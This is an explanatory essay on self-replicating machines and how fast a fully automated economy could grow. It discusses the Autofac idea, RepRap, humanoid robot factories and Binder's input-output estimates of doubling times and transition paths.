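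The electronics would be harder to supply than the tonnage suggests. During the last doubling, to a billion Autofacs, suppliers would have to deliver half a billion sets of processors, cameras and motor controllers in five weeks, about four times the rate at which the world makes smartphones. If they could deliver only 100 million sets a year, the shortage would begin once there were about 14 million Autofacs. The number would then grow by only 100 million a year, and reaching a billion would take about 12 years instead of three.

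A billion Autofacs would also use 3 terawatts, nearly as much electricity as the world generates. Feynman hoped giant windmills would help, because he thought a windmill's output rose with the fifth power of its height. A commenter corrected the exponent to about 2.4. The area the blades sweep grows with the square of the height, and wind is only slightly faster higher up. Doubling the height therefore gives about 5.4 times the output but takes roughly eight times the material. Large turbines are common mainly because they save labor.

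### Whether the steel is the easy part

The main objection in the comments was that weight is the wrong measure. The commenter suggested using the sale value of the parts, or the number of people who make them, instead. Steel is cheap because it is easy to work, so a billion machines that only work steel would be worth much less than you would expect from their tonnage. If they also made electronics, they would have to do the hard part of industry, which the design had left out.

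Feynman replied that he too had been surprised by how little the other parts weighed, and agreed that they were far more valuable per kilogram. In doing so, he conceded most of the objection. Suppose an Autofac needs 55 kilograms of steel at $1 a kilogram and a kilogram of electronics costing $500. Steel is then 98% of the weight of these inputs but about 10% of their cost. Building a steel mill would therefore greatly reduce the weight shipped to Baffin Island but save very little money.

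Another critic objected to the old-fashioned methods that keep the list of outside parts short. Modern shops cut steel with carbide, a very hard material that the Autofac could not make. Feynman would use hardened steel tools, which the Autofac could sharpen and harden again. He argued that some inefficiency was acceptable if it made copying faster. But carbide cuts several times as fast as hardened steel, so doing without it would make copying slower.

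Commenters also asked whether each generation would be less accurate than the last. Feynman answered that machinists solved this problem between about 1750 and 1840, when they learned to make precise tools with less precise ones. For example, rubbing three metal plates against one another in turn, with abrasive between them, eventually makes all three flat. The question led him to add abrasive powder, which he had forgotten, to the list of outside parts.

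### How much of itself RepRap could print

Builders have already tested parts of the idea. *First attempt at self-reproducing machine tool (SRMT)* describes two milling machines that their inventor built in 1995–97. They could make all their own parts except standard ones from a shop. An operator controlled them, as the AI would control the Autofac. The inventor sold one for $300.

RepRap, a 3D printer project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2004, had far more users. The printer melts plastic thread and builds up objects in layers. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) explains that the designers deliberately left assembly to people, who are more dexterous than the machine. In return, the printer would make useful things for its owner, much as a flower rewards a bee with nectar. In May 2008, a RepRap built with plastic parts from another RepRap made its first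 part, a belt tensioner, in 20 minutes.

The project's best-known figure is that its Darwin printer made 48% of its own parts. Other measures give very different results for the same model.

| Measure | Share the printer could make |
|---|---|
| Number of parts, without nuts, bolts and washers | 48% |
| Number of parts, with nuts, bolts and washers | 13% |
| Weight | about 7% |
| Cost of materials | about 3% |

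The two counts come from *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (2009), the thesis of Darwin's designer, Sells. Sells left out the fasteners because glue could replace most of them in a finished product. The weight and cost shares combine figures from two sources. Jones and colleagues give 14 kilograms and €500 of materials for the whole machine. Open Source Ecology's *HydraRaptor’s Second Child* describes a set of 109 printed parts that weighed 931 grams and used about $19 worth of plastic, all of which came from outside. The parts were partly hollow, and solid ones would have been closer to a tenth of the machine's weight.

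The share of its own parts that a machine can make depends on what counts as one part. Sells treated a complete circuit board as a single part. If 109 printed parts are 48% of the total, Darwin has about 227 parts, excluding fasteners. If its boards held 200 components and each counted separately, the share would fall to about 26%. Freitas and Merkle describe a more extreme case, the small Johns Hopkins robot that assembled its own copy and had only four parts: a controller, two treads and a gripper. A robot that could make everything except the controller would score 75% without being able to make any of its own electronics.

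Sells expected a redesign to raise Darwin's share to 67%, and new print heads for resin, metal alloy and flexible plastic to raise it to 94%. Motors, cables, a heating element and some electronic components would remain. The Autofac would need much the same parts from outside, except that it would wind its own motors.

Jones and colleagues estimated that the number of printers based on the design grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later, doubling roughly every three months. They based the estimate partly on sales of electronics kits, which most builders had to buy. But many of the printers were kits with laser-cut parts from ordinary companies, and people assembled all of them.

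Copying did not remain the main way to make RepRap 3D printers. Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) reports that very few owners printed other printers, because a mass-produced one cost less. Sells had estimated that a copy took about a week's work and £300 of materials. An Autofac would face the same competition from ordinary machine-tool factories, unless its lower labor costs outweighed the advantage of their specialized equipment.

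### Factories where robots help build robots

Feynman thought another approach might succeed first, in which humanoid robots enter existing factories and gradually replace the workers who build them. A plant that UBTECH opened in Liuzhou, in southern China, on September 12, 2026, begins to do this. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) puts the plant's planned output at more than 10,000 walking and wheeled robots a year.

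The plant can finish a robot every ten minutes, according to *Des robots qui construisent des robots* (Le Quotidien du Peuple en ligne, 2026). At that speed, 10,000 robots would take about 1,700 hours, or less than a year of single shifts. In *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, Kanchwala (2026) says the robots assist with manufacturing, testing and storage, a more modest role than the slogan "robots build robots" suggests. Digital systems from the German company Siemens manage production.

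Another Chinese company, Leju, opened a pilot line in Shenzhen in April 2026 that assembles a robot in two hours (China Daily, *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line*, 2026). Its larger line in Foshan produces one every 30 minutes, and automatic vehicles deliver the parts (Qiu, *Automated humanoids production line in place*, 2026).

These plants mainly do the last stage of production. Other factories supply chips, battery cells, bearings, and the magnets and wire for motors. UBTECH's robots contain components from Texas Instruments, an American chip maker that has bought Walker S2 robots for its own plants. If those robots became useful there, they would help make parts for later robots. But MERICS describes UBTECH's partnerships with large technology companies so far as pilots and tests.

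Output per robot is a poor guide to how fast such a system could grow. If 100 robots worked at Liuzhou, the plant would produce another 100 in less than four days. The robot industry still could not double every four days, because the chip plants, bearing makers and mines that supply it would not be doubling too.

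## How fast a fully automated US industry could double

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that robot makers and all their suppliers, growing together, could double their output in about a year. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, started with US government records of what each American industry buys and owns. In his calculation, he replaced the workers with robots and computers, and assumed that this system would make all its own inputs by 2017 methods. The figures here come from Part 1 of his series, revised in May 2026.

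### Von Neumann's question

In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how fast an economy could expand if it made all its goods from one another and put everything it made back into production. In his model, workers were never scarce, and their food and clothing counted as inputs to production, like coal or steel. In Binder's version, robots, computer chips and electricity replace the food and clothing.

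The calculation balances what each industry makes against the possible uses of its product:

- materials and parts that other industries use up, such as the steel in a lathe
- replacements for worn-out equipment and buildings
- new equipment and buildings
- household consumption
- exports

Binder drops exports because the economy is closed, and sets consumption to zero to find the maximum growth rate. What remains is

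*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists every industry's yearly output and *g* is the growth rate. The tables *A*, *D* and *B* give the materials, replacements and capital that each industry needs per unit of yearly output. The economy's capital is *Bx*, so growing at rate *g* requires *gBx* of new capital a year.

With most mixes of industries, the economy makes too much of some products or too little of others. Too many steelworks, for example, would produce surplus steel with machines that would have been more useful elsewhere, while too few would leave machine builders short of steel. Only one mix lets every industry grow at the same rate without shortages or surpluses, and no other mix can grow faster for long.

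### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy consists of machine builders and steelworks, and nothing wears out. To produce 1 machine a year, the builders need 1 machine in place and 0.5 units of steel. To produce 1 unit of steel a year, the steelworks need 2 machines in place and 0.1 units of steel.

The steelworks use a tenth of their own output, so they must make 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 units of steel for each new machine, which takes 1.11 machines. With the builders' own machine, the economy needs 2.11 machines for every machine it produces in a year. It can therefore grow at 1/2.11 = 47% a year, doubling in 1.5 years.

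The table shows what 100 machines can produce in a year if the economy divides them differently.

| Machines that build machines | Machines that make steel | Steel left for machine building | New machines | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 18 | 36 | steel |
| 47.4 | 52.6 | 23.7 | 47.4 | none |
| 40 | 60 | 27 | 40 | machine builders |

If steel arrived free from outside, all 100 machines could build machines, so growth would be 100% a year and the economy would double in 0.69 years. Making its own steel cuts this economy's growth rate by more than half, because steelmaking ties up so many machines. If a unit of steel needed only 0.2 machines in place, growth would still be 90%.

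Outside steel is an advantage only while the supply keeps up with demand. Suppose two countries each start with 100 machines. One receives 500 units of outside steel a year, enough for 1,000 new machines, and the other makes its own.

| Year | Machines, with 500 units of outside steel a year | Machines, with home-made steel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 739 | 258 |
| 4 | 2,697 | 665 |
| 6 | 4,697 | 1,715 |
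| 8 | 6,697 | 4,423 |
| 10 | 8,697 | 11,407 |

The importing country is ahead for about nine years. It runs short of steel in the third year, and from then on adds 1,000 machines a year while more and more of its machines stand idle. If it knew how to make steel, it could put the idle machines to work in steelworks. It would then keep its head start, and its growth rate would fall toward 47%.

### The American data

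The government's 2017 input-output tables cover 402 industries, and Binder used the 398 whose products the tables also track separately. Other official tables list what each industry owns, in about 60 categories such as trucks and metalworking machinery. He added roads, water systems and public power plants, which private industry uses without owning, and this raised total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

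He assumed that a robot body would cost $30,000 and work nearly all the time, or about as many hours as four people. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, plus its share of a data center, would cost $425,000 and do the thinking of about 130 workers. The server figure is based on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith of how much computing power matches a human brain, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

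The table shows the maximum growth rate after Binder added each successive cost. The rates compound continuously, so an economy growing at 0.59 a year would be 80% larger after one year.

| Costs included so far | Today's working hours | Round the clock, with normal stoppages | Every hour of the week | Doubling time in years, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 |
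| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 |

Longer hours speed up doubling because the same lathe makes more parts. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two round-the-clock cases, since robots could do maintenance faster than people but tools would still wear out. He assumed that machines age at the same speed however much they run. If wear rose in line with output, the rates in the middle column would be about 0.025 lower.

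Robots and computing slow growth very little because they are cheap compared with the wages they replace. If both cost ten times as much, the rate in the middle column would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years. This is a large drop, although Binder wrote in an August essay that a tenfold rise would not affect growth significantly. The increase could also be more than tenfold, given Carlsmith's range. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* adds that surging demand could raise the price of computing hardware, although better technology would probably bring it down again.

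Binder doubled the capital needed per unit of output in mining and energy. Miners dig the best ore first, so the average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. He estimates that mining a ton of copper would take 1.4 times as much capital in an economy twice today's size and 3.3 times as much in one ten times today's size. Iron, which matters more for machines, would hardly become more expensive.

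Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates there is enough for about one doubling of the capital stock. Replacing fossil fuels entirely would cut the round-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, at the costs he expects in 2030. Both are well below the 0.70 in the table, so doubling the capital needs of mining understates how much growth would slow if the economy stopped burning fossil fuels.

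The construction lags average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. A six-month average corresponds to about a year of building work, because materials arrive throughout the job. If the average for buildings were two years, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 even without the other costs.

### How much people consume

Consumption affects the doubling time more than mining or lags do. In the standard economic model of saving, the share of output that a society reinvests depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Most estimates of this rate imply that an economy with such high returns would reinvest between half and all of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months if half is reinvested.

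Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce. If an automated economy kept doing so and put the remaining fifth into growth, the growth rate would fall from 0.59 to about 0.12 a year, and doubling would take almost six years. Binder thinks competition would prevent that. Two equal countries might each be able to grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the output of the second after two years.

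### An economy of builders and machine makers

The fastest-growing economy would make very different things from today's.

| Industry | Share of US output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | | 1.4% |
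| Data centers | | 0.5% |

At the maximum growth rate, machinery's share is 16 times as large as today. Today's small machinery industry is therefore the kind of bottleneck that Lowe described. The economy can grow at the maximum rate only after this bottleneck is gone, which Binder estimates will take several years.

Such a large shift also takes the economy far from the conditions the tables describe. According to the August essay, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But he was projecting a familiar economy, and nobody has tested the method on one whose machinery industry is 16 times as important. Prices would change too, so Binder warns against taking the shares literally.

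To see whether American industry was unusual, Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries.

| Country | Maximum growth rate | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.39 | 1.8 |
| Italy | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Japan | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Greece | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| United States | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| New Zealand | 0.64 | 1.1 |
| France | 0.68 | 1.0 |

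He left out Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data, and the average for the remaining countries was also 0.54. The American rate is lower here than the 0.61 from the detailed tables, apparently because broad categories average fast-growing industries with slow ones. He found no reliable data for China.

Germany and Japan, two of the world's leading machine-tool exporters, rank as slower than New Zealand, which buys most of its machinery abroad. That is an odd result for a measure of how well an economy can reproduce its machines. The calculation measures how much output a country gets from its capital and assumes that the country could make all of that capital at home, which is plainly false for New Zealand.

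### Imports in the American tables

The same assumption affects the American result, though less severely. The tables Binder used record how much steel or how many bearings an industry bought, whether domestic or imported. The capital records likewise include imported machines. His loop therefore includes imported goods as if American plants had made them by American methods. The main exception is imports with no American equivalent, which are mostly services bought abroad. The tables list these on a separate line, and restricting the calculation to 398 products leaves them out.

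This is better than treating imports as free, but it can still understate the capital and material needed to replace them, because the tables record imported parts at the price the buyer paid. If American plants needed 50% more capital and material to make the same parts, the economy would grow more slowly than the calculation shows. In the two-industry example, if the 0.5 units of steel in each machine were cheap imports and replacing them took home capacity worth 0.75 units, growth would be 38% instead of 47%.

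Some of that price difference would disappear in an automated economy. Many imports are cheap because foreign wages are low, and wages would no longer matter if robots did the work. But the American suppliers replacing those imports would still lack the experience and production volume of the best foreign suppliers.

Machine tools are a moderate case. In the mid-2010s, the United States made roughly $5 billion of machine tools a year and imported about as much, mainly from Japan, Germany and other countries in Europe and East Asia. American manufacturers know how to build most types, so the tables contain usable data on the inputs required, but domestic output would have had to roughly double just to replace the imports.

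The United States depends more on imports for advanced chips. In 2020, American plants had about 12% of the world's chip-making capacity, while the country accounted for about a quarter of demand. Nearly all of the most advanced processors came from Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but it uses lithography machines from the Netherlands. The chip-making machinery category in the American tables describes the etching and deposition machines that American companies build. It has no recipe for a complete extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, because no American company makes one.

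A growth rate of 0.59 is thus more plausible for the whole world, or for a bloc that includes the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, than for the United States alone. A country that lost its foreign suppliers would first have to build the missing industries, and the maximum growth rate does not measure how long that would take.

### Could chips hold everything up?

Several readers of Binder's work doubted that chip production could double every year. A chip plant needs machines from a few specialized suppliers, as China's experience shows, and those suppliers need specialized parts. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* puts ASML's capacity at about 65 extreme ultraviolet machines a year, with waits of 12 to 18 months. It argues that AI could speed up engineering work 100-fold or more and train technicians faster without removing the limits at ASML and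 its suppliers.

That argument assumes AI without humanoid robots, while Binder's economy has as many robots as it needs, so the two conflict less than they seem to. But robots would still have to build the workshops that polish the lenses and assemble the light sources. If lithography output started at 65 machines a year and doubled every 14 months, after five years it would reach about 1,270 a year.

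Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the economy's capital to limit its growth. Data centers are only 0.5% of output at maximum growth. A long wait for equipment does not cap the growth rate, because suppliers can start more machines earlier, though this ties up more capital. He agreed that extreme ultraviolet lithography might be hard to expand quickly, but thought that plants could readily make many more chips of older types. He said he had not studied the question in detail and that a broader category could mask a problem.

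The capital data cover only about 70 groups of industries, so a chip plant gets the same ratio of capital to output as the rest of the electronics industry. Suppose chips are a fifth of the group's output and need $2 of capital per dollar of yearly output, while everything else in the group needs $0.50. The group's average is then $0.80. If an automated economy bought equal dollar amounts of both, the true average would be $1.25, over 50% more than the $0.80 used in the calculation.

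An error of that size would not matter much, because electronics are only 6.4% of output at maximum growth. If they need about as much capital as other products on average, the correction would lower the rate only from 0.79 to about 0.76. Averaging causes much larger errors when one of the things averaged is a part that nobody can make more of at any price. A table of purchases treats a dollar of etching machines the same as a dollar of lithography machines, but a factory cannot print circuits with etching machines.

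In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gave each industry its own construction lag and added a start-up period for chip plants. The growth rate was 0.68 before the extra mining costs, about the same as with his simpler lags. He left out waiting lists for equipment, on the grounds that their length depends on how many orders came earlier, not on how long a machine takes to build. This is reasonable for an economy that has been growing steadily for years, but in a sudden boom buyers would have to wait in the queue.

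A shortage of chips would probably not limit the first few doublings. By Binder's figures, doing the work of America's roughly 160 million workers would take about 1.2 million servers with 10 million H100 chips, or nine times the computing power of Colossus 2. Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) uses the same figure for the brain but is less generous, estimating that all of Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. If they ran around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 44 million people.

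The computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, faster than Binder's economy doubles. But much of that growth came from better designs and from chip plants switching from other products to AI processors. The world's chip-making capacity has grown by less than 10% a year. Once most advanced plants are making AI processors, further growth will require more plants, and the limits at ASML will matter much more.

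An economy short of advanced chips could use older ones. Computing at Huawei's Horinger site costs about two and a half times as much as at Colossus 2, which is well within Binder's tenfold case, where the economy still doubles in a year and a half before accounting for mining costs and lags. More companies know how to make the lithography machines that older chips need, but Huawei's chips still depend on foreign parts and Dutch lithography machines.

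### Other estimates of the doubling time

A robot can earn back its cost much faster than a whole economy can double. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give the example of a $100,000 robot that does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, and so would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also suggests that a robot population paying for its own growth might double in months.

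These short doubling times leave most of the supply chain out of the loop, as the two-industry example does when steel is free. A robot's price includes only a small charge for the use of a factory that may last ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the industry would have to pay for a second factory within a year. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raised their estimate to between one and two years. They then lowered it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

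They put more weight on another method, which compares the value factories add with the capital they own. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The comparison assumes that mines, builders and power companies produce as much per dollar of capital as factories do. Power companies produce much less, so Binder's full set of industries is a better guide.

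| Estimate | What the economy has to build | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, robots in existing factories | robots | 5 months |
| Davidson and Hadshar, robots in new factories | robots and factories | about 1 year |
| Davidson and Hadshar, manufacturing capital | factories and their equipment | about 1 year or less |
| Hanson, as Trammell and Korinek report | robots and equipment that keep getting cheaper | about 1.5 years |
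| Binder, with mining costs and lags | everything in 398 industries | 1.2 years |

The agreement around one year is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with the idea for the manufacturing comparison, and call their own work a rough research note. They conclude in one place that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, and in another that this would take "a few years".

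The economist Robin Hanson made an independent estimate in 2001, but his model includes improving technology, while Binder's has no new technology. In Hanson's model, growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year once robots become cheaper than workers. The model assumes that the cost of equipment halves every two years, as the cost of computing did at the time. Without that improvement, growth would have slowed because the model has a fixed amount of land.

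Trammell and Korinek do not estimate a doubling time. In their simplest model, growth is the share of output that people save times the number of machines a machine can build in a year, which they do not estimate. They also show that when production needs a fixed resource such as land, output grows at *h*/(1 − *α*), where *α* is capital's share of all income and *h* is the rate at which technology improves. Today *α* is about a third. With full automation and a 5% share for land, it would be 95%. If technology improved by 1% a year, growth would rise from 1.5% to 20% a year. Without technological improvement, growth would eventually stop.

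Their review also describes a model by the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which human labor can be the missing input. Robots can do any job in ordinary production but are worse than people at making robots. If one robot, with plenty of equipment, produces less than one new robot, robot makers keep relying on people, and the number of people limits output. If it produces more than one, robots multiply and growth continues. Mookherjee and Ray named this condition for continued growth after von Neumann, and Binder assumes it holds because his robots can do everything a worker can.

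### What critics dispute

Critics have mostly doubted that an economy could ever reach the conditions Binder assumes, and few have challenged his arithmetic. A writer who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible, but that we learn very little from it about how likely one is. Binder partly agrees. He writes that people who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

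He thinks that a few jobs AI cannot do would only delay fast growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This works if most people can learn the remaining task. If the task is polishing lenses for lithography machines, the economy will run out of skilled workers long before production has grown 20-fold.

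Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the general case for growth above 30% a year. They cautioned against high confidence because such forecasts apply economic models in untested conditions. They still gave about even odds that growth would rise at least tenfold if AI arrived this century that could do everything people can do. Trammell and Korinek looked for early signs in the supply chains for robots and computers and had found little by 2025. That is weak evidence against Binder's calculation, because it starts from full automation.

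The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much. It also notes that rich countries struggle to sustain even 3% growth. That struggle is poor evidence about an automated economy, because today's economies cannot manufacture more workers. The objection about resources is stronger, and Binder's own estimates support much of it. At ten times today's output, copper mines would be approaching ore too poor for current methods, and no plausible supply of oil would be enough. An economy that doubled every 14 months would reach that size in about four years, and it could keep up that pace only by changing the 2017 methods the calculation is based on.

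## Converting today's economy to one that copies itself

An economy can double every 14 months only if it already has the right mix of industries. At that pace, construction, machinery and metals would make up about half of American output, compared with about 7% today. Binder therefore estimated how long the United States would take to build up those industries. He again assumed full automation and 2017 production methods, and found that electricity generation would double in about four years, then double again in another two.

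### A small automated sector

Suppose investors set up an automated sector with its own mines, power stations and machine plants. It makes all its own inputs and reinvests all its output, so by itself its capital *K* grows at the maximum growth rate, *g*. The rest of the economy produces *Y* a year and invests a share *s* of that in the new sector. The sector's capital then rises by *gK* + *sY* a year. Starting from nothing, after *t* years it is

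*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the rest of the economy. If each unit of yearly output takes *v* units of capital, the sector needs capital of *vY*, and the time it takes to get there is

*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gv*/*s*).

The share invested appears only inside the logarithm, so it has a weak effect. The table gives the years to the first doubling when capital is worth three years' output.

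| Share of output invested in the sector | *g* = 0.3 | *g* = 0.6 | *g* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Binder's own figures for the time to the doubling are about five years with 13% invested and about twelve years with 0.1%. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, the sector takes a little under four years to grow tenfold, so investing a tenth as much delays the doubling by that long.

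Americans spend about 13% of national output on buildings, housing and equipment, and Binder treats this as a rough upper limit on what they could divert to the automated sector. That limit is too high because most of the spending replaces things that have worn out. If all of it were diverted, the rest of the economy would shrink, but the model assumes it stays the same size.

### What the rest of the economy can supply

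The human-run economy supplies the automated sector from outside, much as foreign countries supplied India. In the simple model, outside investment makes up a share e^(−*gt*) of the capital the sector adds at time *t*, whatever the value of *s*. At a growth rate *g* of 0.6 a year, that share is 55% after one year, 17% after three and 5% after five.

The share can fall this way only if the sector can eventually make everything itself. Suppose a fifth of every new machine has to come from outside, and outside supply stays at 13% of today's output. Growth is exponential for the first 2.7 years, and then the sector adds the same amount of capital every year. Total output takes six years to double instead of four and a half, and another nine years to double again instead of less than two.

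At first the automated sector could buy almost anything it lacked, including chips, bearings, electricity and trucking, because its orders would be small. Its orders would soon become large relative to the output of some industries. The table uses the industry shares from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* to show how big the sector could get before it needed as much of a product as American plants make today.

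| Product | Size of the automated sector, as a share of US output |
|---|---|
| Machinery | 6% |
| Primary metals | 9% |
| Fabricated metals | 16% |
| Electronics | 17% |
| Construction | 24% |
| Motor vehicles | 29% |

If 13% of national output were invested, the automated sector would reach the machinery limit in about a year. At 1%, it would take about four years. In practice, the sector would run short sooner because other businesses also need machinery, though imports would help. Machine plants therefore have to be among the first things the sector builds.

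### Planning with 71 industries

Binder's fuller model covers the whole American economy in 71 industries, instead of dividing it into an automated sector and the rest. An imagined planner decides at each moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capital to add to that industry. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows.

The planner also has to keep household consumption at today's level. Net exports stay fixed, so America's existing trade continues, but domestic plants have to supply any goods needed beyond present imports. As in the calculation of the maximum growth rate, the model assumes that the country can make these additional goods by American methods.

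If a plan is long enough, its final goal hardly affects what the economy should build for most of it. This result is the turnpike theorem, which the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named in 1958 after American highways. A driver takes the highway for a long trip, even if it means a detour at each end, but not for a short one. Likewise, a planner with enough time should first build up the mix of industries that grows fastest, then switch near the end to whatever goods the country wants.

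Suppose a country has 10 units of capital in machine plants and 90 in power stations. Each unit in machine plants makes half a unit of new equipment a year, for either machine plants or power stations, and nothing wears out. The planner wants as much generating capacity as possible by a deadline. A unit added to the machine plants with four years left can make two units of power equipment by the deadline, but a unit added with one year left can make only half a unit. The planner should therefore expand the machine plants until two years before the deadline, and then build only power stations.

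| Length of plan, years | Years spent expanding machine plants | Power capital at the end | Power capital if the planner builds only power stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 135 | 115 |
| 10 | 8 | 636 | 140 |

Machine plants in this example use no electricity or steel, so the fastest-growing mix is machine plants alone. In the 71-industry model, machine plants need electricity, steel, buildings and chips, so the planner has to expand all of these together.

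### The turnpike in Japanese planning

In *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System*, Tsukui (1966) proved a strong version of the turnpike theorem for an input-output economy where each industry can choose among several recipes. For most of the planning period, the best path uses only recipes that are profitable at the prices of the fastest-growing economy.

Tsukui then worked with Japanese data in *Application of a turnpike theorem to planning for efficient accumulation* (1968), and returned to the subject in *Efficient paths of accumulation and the turnpike of the Japanese economy* (Murakami, Tokoyama and Tsukui, 1970). The Japanese government used the resulting model in its planning.

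Japan's high growth does not test the theorem, however, because the government did not run the economy the way the planner does. *Japan's High-Growth Postwar Period* (Yoshioka and Kawasaki, 2016) explains that the government's economic plans gave private firms forecasts and guidelines, not orders. In one plan, the government said it would avoid direct controls as far as possible.

Another Japanese economist, Michio Morishima, presented a turnpike theorem at the meeting where Mahalanobis discussed his fertilizer example. The theorem assumed that owners of capital reinvested all their income. Morishima conceded that this did not fit any real economy unless the state owned every industry, and that he could not yet prove the theorem for a mixture of public and private firms. Binder's transition model has the same difficulty, because it shows how fast an economy could change if someone directed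 all investment well, but private investors would have to find roughly the same path by following prices.

### When electricity doubles

Industries grow at very different speeds in the model. Machinery and primary metals double within months, because the country makes so little of them now. Utilities, mainly electricity and gas, are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth, because they are already large and new power stations take a lot of capital. Since everything else needs energy, Binder uses utilities as his measure of the economy's size.

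| Utilities output compared with today | Free labor, today's hours | Robots and computing, today's hours | Robots and computing, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Paying for robots and computing adds only a few months. Running plants around the clock saves almost two years on the first doubling, which supports Feldman's advice to get more out of existing plants before building new ones. Later doublings are faster because by then the economy has more of the right industries. The third doubling takes 1.1 years with plants running around the clock, close to the one-year doubling time of the 71-industry model at its maximum growth rate.

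These figures assume new plants start work at once. Binder thinks realistic lags would average 0.3 to 0.5 years across buildings and equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The next table adds lags, limits the share of output the economy invests, and assumes every plant runs round the clock.

| Most that the economy invests | Twice today's utilities, no lag | Twice, half-year lag | Four times, half-year lag | Twice, one-year lag | Four times, one-year lag |
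|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above today's consumption | 2.4 years | 4.1 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| 50% of output | 2.6 years | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% of output | 3.8 years | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.7 | over 10 |

Investing more than about 70% of output brings no further gain because, as in Feldman's model, machine-making capacity limits investment at first.

Robots are not the constraint. In the model, their number passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Epoch AI separately studied robot supply chains and thought factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

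The starting point is less certain. The model assumes that investors begin the build-out immediately and that automated construction already works well. Delays in either would add to the times in the table. But the economy may shift toward automation and machine-making before AI can do every job, which would shorten the transition.

### Why scrapping old capital helps little

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment. Binder tested whether converting some of it would help by letting the planner demolish plants and buildings and recover part of their value as materials, equipment or usable structures. Even with unrealistically high recovery, utilities doubled at most a few months sooner.

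Most of the existing capital produces things that people still need, and consumption cannot fall in the model. Much of the rest is houses, shops and offices, which are of little use for making machines. Feldman had made the same point about looms and rolling mills.

Binder also let households postpone buying durable goods, such as cars and appliances, and found a negligible effect. He put these goods at less than 2% of consumption. That looks low, since they make up about a tenth of consumer spending in the American national accounts, although that figure includes imports and retailers' markups. Car plants are also better suited to making robots than most factories, so a pause in car buying might help more than it does in the model.

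### Human work as an outside input

In the early years the automated sector would need people as well as products. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and thinks factories might employ more people during the boom. Forethought notes that producing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even after someone had built a perfect one.

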